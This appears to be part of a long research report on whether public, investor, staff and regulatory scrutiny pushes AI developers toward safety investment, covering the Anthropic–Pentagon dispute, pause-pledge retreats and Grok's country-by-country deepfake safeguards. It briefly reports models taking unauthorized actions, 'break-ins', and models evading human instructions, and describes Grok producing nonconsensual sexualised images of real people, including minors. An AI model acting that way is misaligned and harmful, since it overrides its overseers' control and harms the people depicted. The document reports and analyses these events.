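Some people argue that caution is good for sales. Their main example is Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking safety seriously and has grown quickly among business customers. In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey quoted by Willison (2024), the reason companies gave most often for changing models was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). Anthropic's share of the business market had doubled to 24%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 34%.

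This evidence is weaker than it looks because Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, safety's lead over price is only two points, and the question combined safety with security. According to the same passage, some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Buyers may sincerely say they value safety and still wait for a better model before switching.

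Figures on actual use are also inconclusive. The venture capital firm a16z later found that 44% of the large companies it surveyed were using Anthropic's models in production. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies, tracked by the data firm YipitData, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. After a scandal, those companies could move spending from one developer to the other without cancelling anything, and the change would not show up in a count of customers.

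OpenAI's lead doesn't disprove the argument that customers reward safety, because OpenAI had a head start and Anthropic was catching up. But Anthropic would also have caught up if buyers had just preferred its models for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where companies chose between equally capable models with different safety records. A reputation for caution can also lose customers. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions. On this evidence, a safety reputation may help a developer win a sale when the competing products are similar, but there is little sign that it makes up for a weaker product.

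### ChatGPT users and the Pentagon deal

The same dispute is the best-documented test of how consumers react. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday, February 27, 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI, so users were reacting to how the two companies dealt with the government. Nothing suggests that they were comparing safety tests.

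Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, according to data from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's US downloads doubled in two days, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Claude's daily US users rose about 27% over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, and if that ratio held in the United States, Claude's gain equaled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users.

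ChatGPT soon returned to the top of the store, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* (2026) called the backlash "short-lived". A boycott campaign, QuitGPT, had begun in early February, before the deal. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports that the campaign's organizers counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, a figure nobody has verified. Even if all of them had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 1.4% of its 50 million subscribers.

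Claude's gains lasted longer than ChatGPT's losses. Edison Research ran two surveys of about 1,000 American adults each, one before the dispute peaked and one in May (PPC Land, 2026).

| Chatbot | Used in the past week, February 5–9 | Used in the past week, May 14–18 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini | 25% | 38% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14% | 17% |
| Claude | 4% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 4% |
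| Grok | 7% | 6% |

ChatGPT's share grew despite the boycott. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained more points than Claude, so a large part of the growth must have had other causes. Still, the share of Americans who had heard of Claude rose from 21% to 42%, and the dispute probably contributed.

Surveys by the research group Epoch AI found that 3.0% of American adults used Claude weekly in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The upward trend is barely statistically significant, and Epoch AI warns that it can't attribute the rise to any particular event. The first survey took place several days after the Pentagon deal, so there is no figure from before the deal.

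Card payments show a longer rise. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that, in data from 28 million American consumers, the number paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after a spike in March. But eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) dates the steepest rise to late January through February, when Anthropic was also advertising heavily and launching products. According to Digiday, Claude had already climbed from 131st among free apps on January 30 to the top 20 for most of February.

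ChatGPT was already losing market share before the dispute. Its share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Anyone comparing the months before and after the dispute would therefore attribute some of that earlier decline to the Pentagon deal.

Most people who paid for ChatGPT at the end of December were still subscribed six months later, according to YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*. The share was 80.4% among those who paid only for ChatGPT and 72.5% among the 6% who also paid for Claude, though the data may miss some cancellations. People who already have an alternative may find it easier to leave, but they may also have been less satisfied with ChatGPT to begin with.

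The dispute shows that consumers can react to harms that fall mainly on others, such as the use of AI in weapons. But it took a public fight with the president to provoke that reaction, and Americans could also imagine being targets of mass surveillance themselves. Grok may have lost some users because of its repeated scandals. It was the only chatbot in Edison's table that didn't grow, but its one-point fall is well within the margin of error.

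### Share prices

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how a share would have moved without the news, usually from its past relationship with the wider market, and treat the gap between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applied this method to five American companies that had AI incidents. The companies lost 21.04% on average in the short term, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

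Studies covering hundreds of cyberattacks tend to find losses closer to 1% than 21%. With only five companies, one collapse can dominate the average. If one company's shares fell by 85% and the other four companies' shares fell by 5% each, the average loss would be 21%. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without incidents, so some may already have been in trouble. They also used AI rather than developing it, so their losses are weak evidence of how investors would treat a developer.

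Developers are hard to study because several of the most important had no public share price when their failures came out. Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately held in July 2026, when their models' break-ins became public. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious chatbot scandal might hardly move their shares. SpaceX, which listed in June, is now heavily invested in AI, but its rocket business also affects its share price.

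Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that using rivals' shares as a benchmark can also distort estimates of a developer's losses. Suppose a developer's shares fall by 5% after an incident and its rivals' rise by 2% because investors expect them to gain customers. A researcher who uses the rivals as the benchmark will report a loss of 7%. If the incident instead makes investors worry about the whole industry and the rivals' shares fall by 4%, the same method gives a loss of only 1%.

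Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The company had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Investors bought the shares despite the warning, though it may have lowered the price they were willing to pay.

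Eleven days later, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares jumped on the news.

Investors may have thought the delay would prevent an expensive failure, or they may have liked something else in the announcement, which also called for the whole industry to slow down. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally move. On the first of those days they fell from more than $111 to about $97. But the jump is at least a counterexample to the idea that investors always punish a developer for slowing down.

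## What insiders say and where the money and staff go

A company's staff know which safety tests it ran, which it dropped and why, but they rarely discuss this in public. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed model builders and testers about these decisions and measured how much developers publish.

### Less reporting on bias and the environment

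Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven social effects and scored each source from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This gap exaggerates the difference in effort because the researchers looked for outside studies on each subject, so the ones they found covered that subject, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it skipped.

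Developers also reported less in 2025 than in 2022. The table averages the researchers' quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models released in each quarter.

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
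| Financial cost | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Different companies released models in the two periods, which could explain some of the drop. But Reuel and colleagues found the same pattern within individual companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 2 and some earlier models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic also reported less over time. The trend for bias is less steady than that for environmental cost, since the average for bias rose from 0.3 to 1.1 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

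AI companies became much better known over these years, and several groups began grading them on transparency. If attention reliably led companies to disclose more, most of these scores should have risen.

The scores measure only disclosure, so they don't show that developers tested less. Reuel and colleagues also left out dangers such as biological weapons, so their results may not apply to the tests in developers' safety frameworks.

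### Reasons to test and reasons to keep quiet

The researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Only five worked at for-profit companies, and the rest came from non-profits, universities and a civil society group. The researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts. Their interview guide called for showing people charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends, so some may have offered a plausible reason for a decline they hadn't noticed.

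One of the five, who works on model design at an American company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee didn't mention journalists or campaigners, though they can influence both customers and lawmakers.

Reputation seems to matter most for faults that are easy to show. The same interviewee said that sensitive content gets very intensive evaluation, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because they fear for their reputations, and that they see less reputational risk in bias or unequal performance. Anyone can understand a screenshot of a chatbot producing hate speech, but it is harder to turn a model's 4% higher error rate for one group into a news story.

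Fear of bad publicity can also make companies publish less. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. The American model designer similarly said that their company downplays bias because of the political climate.

Withholding test results is a sensible strategy if outsiders punish a bad result more than silence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its results will look bad. A bad result would cost it $10 million in lost business, and publishing nothing would cost it $3 million. Publishing would therefore cost $4 million on average, so the company stays quiet. It would publish if silence cost more than $4 million, for example because large customers refused to buy a model without the results. More criticism of bad results would make it even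 less willing to publish.

The same fear could discourage testing itself, since a company that never runs a test has no result to leak or hand over in a lawsuit. The interviews don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that companies may disclose less in response to scrutiny, which makes disclosure an even less reliable guide to safety investment.

### Computing power and staff

Direct figures on safety investment are scarce. The main public ones come from just two companies.

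| Company | Public figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023, promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years | How much it delivered |
| OpenAI | In 2026, estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it checks | How much of its work it checks |
| Anthropic | In April 2026, began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | How many people already did this work |
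| Anthropic | In one week of July 2026, used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety | Any other week |
| Anthropic | By November 2026, had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow | The total before and after |

None of these gives a safety budget or the number of people who work on safety. Outsiders can't calculate whether either company spends a larger share of its money on safety than it did three years ago, or compare the two companies.

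OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was the most specific promise of safety investment any large developer had made. The compute was for a new group, the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

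The pledge received wide press coverage, and OpenAI could have shown it was keeping its promise by publishing one number a year. Instead, the public learned of the apparent shortfall almost a year later, from people who knew the team. Until then, outsiders had little chance to enforce the pledge because they couldn't see whether OpenAI was breaking it.

Team closures are easier to see than budgets but hard to interpret. In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company that closes a team may be cutting the work, or it may be moving the same people closer to the engineers who build the models.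 Headcounts from before and after a closure would help show which happened.

Anthropic's staff moves are better documented. Anthropic reports that the 150 engineers moved only temporarily and that by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, also took on security and safeguard work. The later moves may be a greater sacrifice for the company, because they involve people who would otherwise have been improving the next model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group of more than 100 includes several of the company's most senior leaders in capability research.

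Even large staff moves, though, cost little compared with compute. If each of the 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, reassigning them for three months uses about $38 million of staff time, less than 0.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

A company can add staff without checking each model more thoroughly. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating tasks for reinforcement learning faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide how to handle every task the software flagged, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings. If a company doubles its reviewers while the number of tasks quadruples, each task gets half as much attention, even though safety spending has gone up.

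### The retreat from promises to pause

A developer that promises to stop training agrees to give up revenue and progress, so the promise is in principle one of the largest safety investments it can offer. Four leading developers made some version of this promise and later weakened it.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind | February 2026: dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |
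| OpenAI | 2023: not deploy a model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and not develop one further if it stayed above "high" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold if safeguards weren't ready, or take other precautions | February 2025: may make its precautions depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
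| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk | By mid-2026: published a more detailed framework, but with a weaker pledge in the view of outside reviewers |

The stated reason was mainly competition. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI promised to limit its own exception by first confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly announcing any adjustment, and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

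The expert panel behind the AI Safety Index rejected this reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the wording of OpenAI's exception, which requires that the change not meaningfully add to the overall risk, though OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

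A deeper problem with promises that depend on rivals is that they fail in a race between careless developers, which is when a pause would matter most. Suppose each of four companies has a 20% chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 59%, and the other three can then cite that as a reason to do the same.

Companies can reasonably reply that a promise to stop unilaterally may be worth little if they would abandon it under pressure. A conditional promise could hold if developers could check on one another, as Askell and colleagues proposed.

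The weaker frameworks still have some force, since OpenAI's required it to slow work on Astra in August 2026.

All four companies made these changes under heavy scrutiny, but the public can follow a company closely and still overlook the decision that matters most for safety. Anthropic dropped its pledge in the last week of February 2026, just as its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. Many people downloaded Claude over the following days, evidently not put off by the weaker pledge, if they had heard of it.

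### A delay that no incident prompted

Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back its next model, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out rules he wants Congress to adopt and described steps Anthropic was already taking, including this delay. He said that no safety or security incident had caused it, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits what people intend.

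Constantin lists several other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse, which delayed some launches. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on future ones. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

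Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers it less significant. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pausing AI research altogether. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

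The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

These estimates don't measure how much Anthropic has invested. A six-week delay can cost a company a lot of revenue and still slow the arrival of dangerous AI by only a few days. It can also make the weights much harder to steal, a benefit the estimates leave out. The estimates do show why a delay's length is a poor guide to its benefit, because a 14-day wait repeated for each new model could delay dangerous capabilities by more than a single 42-day pause.

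Outside attention may have prompted the delay even if no incident did. Ortutay notes that pressure on the industry had grown in recent months as models appeared to evade human instructions. The AI Office had been asking Anthropic questions since October. Amodei also had a political reason to act, since he was asking Congress for a law and could argue more convincingly for rules his own company had begun to follow.

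Another possible cause is growing danger inside the company. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A developer could slow down in response even without scrutiny from reporters or regulators.

### Staff who fear their own models

On November 24, six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several called their executives out of touch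 with the danger.

The number of sources is unusually large, but it doesn't show how common these views are. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and some people familiar with a company's debates don't work there.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model. Mills's article can't have caused that delay, which came first, though Anthropic's leaders presumably knew about the concerns before Axios did.

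Employees had been pressing for a slowdown since the summer. By the end of August, many of Anthropic's staff had signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. Amodei published his first essay on the subject in September, and the delay followed in November. This order is consistent with staff having influenced the company. But some senior leaders also signed the letter, so it may show agreement between staff and management more than pressure from staff.

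Amodei credits recruits with influence over other companies as well. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

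This is a plausible way for reputation to affect safety investment, and it resembles Johnson's finding that employers feared their workers' reactions to news of safety violations. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may overstate how much the practice mattered to them. Rivals would then be reacting to a false impression. He also objects that Anthropic pushes others to develop dangerous AI faster by racing to lead the industry, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

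Anthropic may be losing its appeal to researchers who worry about AI safety. Nolan reports that the company, now worth about $1 trillion, is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. If fewer people from that movement want to work there, Anthropic will find it harder to recruit some of the staff most likely to object when it compromises on safety.

One proposal in the internal debates is for the companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use instead of releasing them. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would also reduce outside scrutiny because outsiders couldn't test them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

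### Competition, conviction and outside attention

Competition has the clearest effect on the pause pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have different owners, founders and reputations, yet all four moved in the same direction. A shared pressure explains this better than four unrelated changes of mind. Blaming rivals is convenient for a company, but race models also predict that developers who fear falling behind will take fewer precautions.

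Conviction explains Anthropic's safety work in spring 2026, before its models' break-ins became public, better than outside scrutiny does. But conviction didn't lead the company to its weakest spot, the tests run by outside partners. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The company was already willing to spend on safety, and the attention that followed OpenAI's disclosure changed where the money went.

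Staff pressure has a more mixed record. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after the team's leaders left. When someone resigns over safety, the developer loses a skilled employee, but it also loses someone who was arguing for more safety work. A resignation may therefore do little good unless many people leave together or the public hears why.

Staff pressure is hard to separate from outside attention. Leike's complaint about computing power became news because he posted it publicly, and people who knew of the debates told Axios about the fears over unreleased models. Both companies then had to respond publicly to concerns their employees had been raising internally.

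## Whether less-watched countries and languages get less-tested models

People in most countries use the same few chatbots, but most of the reporters, regulators and researchers who examine them work in a handful of rich countries. If developers respond to scrutiny, users elsewhere could be less well protected. A developer could release a less-tested model in a country where few outsiders are watching, or release the same model there with fewer safeguards. It could also use the same model and safeguards everywhere, but the safeguards could work less well in some languages.

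No public evidence shows a large developer releasing a less-tested model for a particular country. In one clear case, involving sexual images made with Grok, a safeguard covered some countries and not others. The evidence that safeguards work less well in some languages is much broader, though a lot of it comes from older models.

### Tests that every market shares

An invented example shows why scrutiny in one country can protect people in another. Suppose a developer sells its model in market A, which has aggressive newspapers and regulators, and market B, which has few of either. A serious fault would cost the developer an expected 60 in A and 5 in B, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. For simplicity, each precaution in the table prevents those same losses.

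| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss avoided in A | Expected loss avoided in B | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model itself | 50 in total | 60 | 5 | Runs the test once, and both markets benefit |
| Testing in the local language | 10 per market | 60 | 5 | Tests in A, not in B |
| Switching off a risky feature | 8 of revenue per market | 60 | 5 | Switches it off in A, keeps it on in B |

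The developer tests the model itself because spending 50 avoids expected losses of 65. The expected loss in market B is too small to justify that test alone, so people there benefit from scrutiny in A and depend on it. If newspapers in A lost interest and the expected loss there fell to 40, the total would be 45, less than the cost of the test, and the developer would skip it for everyone.

People in B do worse when the developer has to repeat a precaution in each market. Small countries can partly overcome this if they share a language. Swahili speakers, for instance, live in several East African countries, so one set of tests could serve them all. Three countries like B with a common language would bring the avoided loss to 15, more than the 10 that a language test costs.

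The risky feature earns the developer 8 in B and carries an expected loss of 5, so keeping it on there is worth 3. If running a separate version for B costs more than 3, the developer will switch the feature off in both markets.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU standards to other countries, which happens because global companies find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere. The effect occurs only if the EU market is too valuable for companies to leave and separating markets is expensive. The German broadcaster DW attributes much of the EU's leverage over technology companies to the size of its market.

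Training two versions of a frontier model would be very expensive, while blocking a feature by location is cheap. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for tests of the model itself, including any that result from the EU's duties on frontier models, and weak for filters and features.

### How Grok's safeguards came to differ by country

In late December 2025, some X users began asking Grok in public posts to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on January 2 that the pictures included images of minors in minimal clothing, which appeared to violate Grok's own rules. The same day, the French government accused Grok of producing "clearly illegal" content.

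At the peak, people used Grok to make sexualized images thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

The table sets out what outsiders did in January and how X and xAI responded.

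| Dates | Outside pressure | Company's response | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 to 9 | France complained; the UK regulator Ofcom contacted X | Only paying users could create images through Grok's replies on X | No limit by country |
| January 10 to 14 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom and California opened investigations | Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing | No limit by country |
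| January 10 to 14 | As above | Grok would no longer generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal |
| January 16 to 21 | The Philippines blocked Grok | xAI promised a version without image manipulation or pornography | The Philippines |

Only paying users could still make pictures with Grok on X. X said this restriction would make it easier to hold abusive users accountable, but it left an obvious gap because the separate Grok app still made pictures for free, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.

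On January 14, X announced stronger measures, including limits on editing photos and generating new images with Grok. According to the statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the editing limit covered all users, but X would geoblock the generation of new images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press article, instead reported that Grok would stop editing photos in places where that is against the law.

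This geoblock is the best evidence that a developer has given people in some countries weaker safeguards on the same model. X had, or at least said it had, a working filter that it could have switched on everywhere, but it used the filter only where the law required. The decision fits the last row of the invented example, in which separating markets costs little.

But X based its restrictions on each country's law, not on how much attention the country gets. American reporters covered the scandal heavily, yet the US government did little to intervene. Kurtenbach reports that on January 15 the Associated Press could still make images of people in bikinis with a free account in California. An American woman could therefore have less protection than a woman in a country with a stricter law and far fewer technology reporters.

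A geoblock based on the user's location doesn't fully protect the people pictured. Someone in a country without a law against these images can still make one of a woman who lives in a country that has such a law, and she is harmed wherever the user is.

### Small markets that forced a response

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later, both without waiting for the large Western regulators. Malaysia had already warned the companies and had found that their safeguards relied mostly on users reporting images afterwards, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines made Grok's return conditional on the companies obeying local law.

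The companies made concessions quickly. The Philippine cybercrime agency lifted its ban on Grok within a week, after xAI agreed to remove image manipulation from the "local version" (DZRH, *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms*). The agency said xAI would modify Grok specifically for the country (NTD, *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok*, 2026). Malaysia restored access in late January (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia did so on February 1, after X made a written commitment (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*).

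The Philippine promise was stricter than anything X had offered Americans. So a country that gets little international coverage doesn't have to accept weaker safeguards, provided its government is willing to block the product. Blocking a product costs a government much less than building a team that can test models. But it works best against faults that anyone can see. Officials in Manila would have had no reason to block Grok if xAI had skipped a test in private. The promise is also not evidence that the local version of Grok worked as promised.

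The blocks may also have helped people elsewhere, since X announced its limit on editing photos three days after Malaysia acted. But Ofcom opened its investigation the same week, and California announced one on the day of X's announcement, so the dates don't establish which government's action led to the limit.

### Later tests of Grok

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the new rules by giving Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. A drop this small could be due to chance.

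Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused. xAI later told a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools. No developer can, but three rivals had stopped the kind that Grok still allowed in most attempts, which bears on why Grok's safeguards were weak.

The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the images in such large numbers. The company had made more progress on public posts than on private chats, so anyone judging the fix from X alone would have thought it far more complete than it was.

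Strict laws didn't guarantee protection either. One of the reporters who got sexualised images was in London, although a lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain can be prosecuted for creating such images without consent. The published counts don't separate British attempts from American ones, so they can't show whether the geoblock made a difference. A fair test would be to send the same requests on the same day, through the same app, from accounts in countries with and without a relevant law.

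In June, WIRED found explicit deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the reported links, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Removing the examples a reporter has found is a minimal response, and it does nothing for women whose pictures nobody has reported.

### What courts and regulators have done

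A Dutch court acted against Grok before the larger regulators did. Offlimits, a non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, sued, and on March 26 the Amsterdam court banned Grok from making nonconsensual undressing images of people who live in the Netherlands. *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that xAI's lawyers had argued that the company shouldn't be penalized for the actions of malicious users and that it had already tightened its safeguards in January. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of noncompliance, capped at €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

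Offlimits (2026) argues that the ruling applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the people in a photograph live, so the only way to be sure of protecting Dutch residents is to switch off the function for everyone. If so, the ruling could create a small-scale Brussels effect, in which one market's rule changes the product everywhere. But this is the winning side's reading, and xAI could try to avoid a worldwide shutdown of the function by finding a way to identify Dutch residents.

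The other cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, describes a case still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But it acknowledged in February that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits when applied to AI chatbots.

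During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault had little to do with the Grok reports that started the case. X has also met targets it agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of illegal content faster, and Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). British users may therefore have gained more from the investigation than they will from the eventual ruling.

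The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still pending in early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

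X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's rules on this subject are among the strictest in the world, but they didn't make X assess Grok before the scandal.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing rules. The ban may not help people outside the EU at all, because X has already shown it can limit a restriction to places where it is legally required.

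### Launch dates and child-safety features

Developers often release products in different countries at different times, and EU users have repeatedly had to wait. Google opened its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) to users in the US and UK in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its US launch, and at first offered only text chat there.

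These delays somewhat support the idea that weaker rules let companies release products sooner. They don't show that the rest of the world got a less-tested model, because the disputes were mainly about personal data and neither company said it had used the time to test for dangerous capabilities. Europeans may still have gained some safety from waiting, since users elsewhere had already spent months finding the product's faults.

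Strict rules can also delay a safeguard. When OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026, it said EU users would get it some weeks later because of regional requirements. Treating a late launch as a sign of caution would be misleading here, because teenagers in the more heavily regulated market waited longer for protection.

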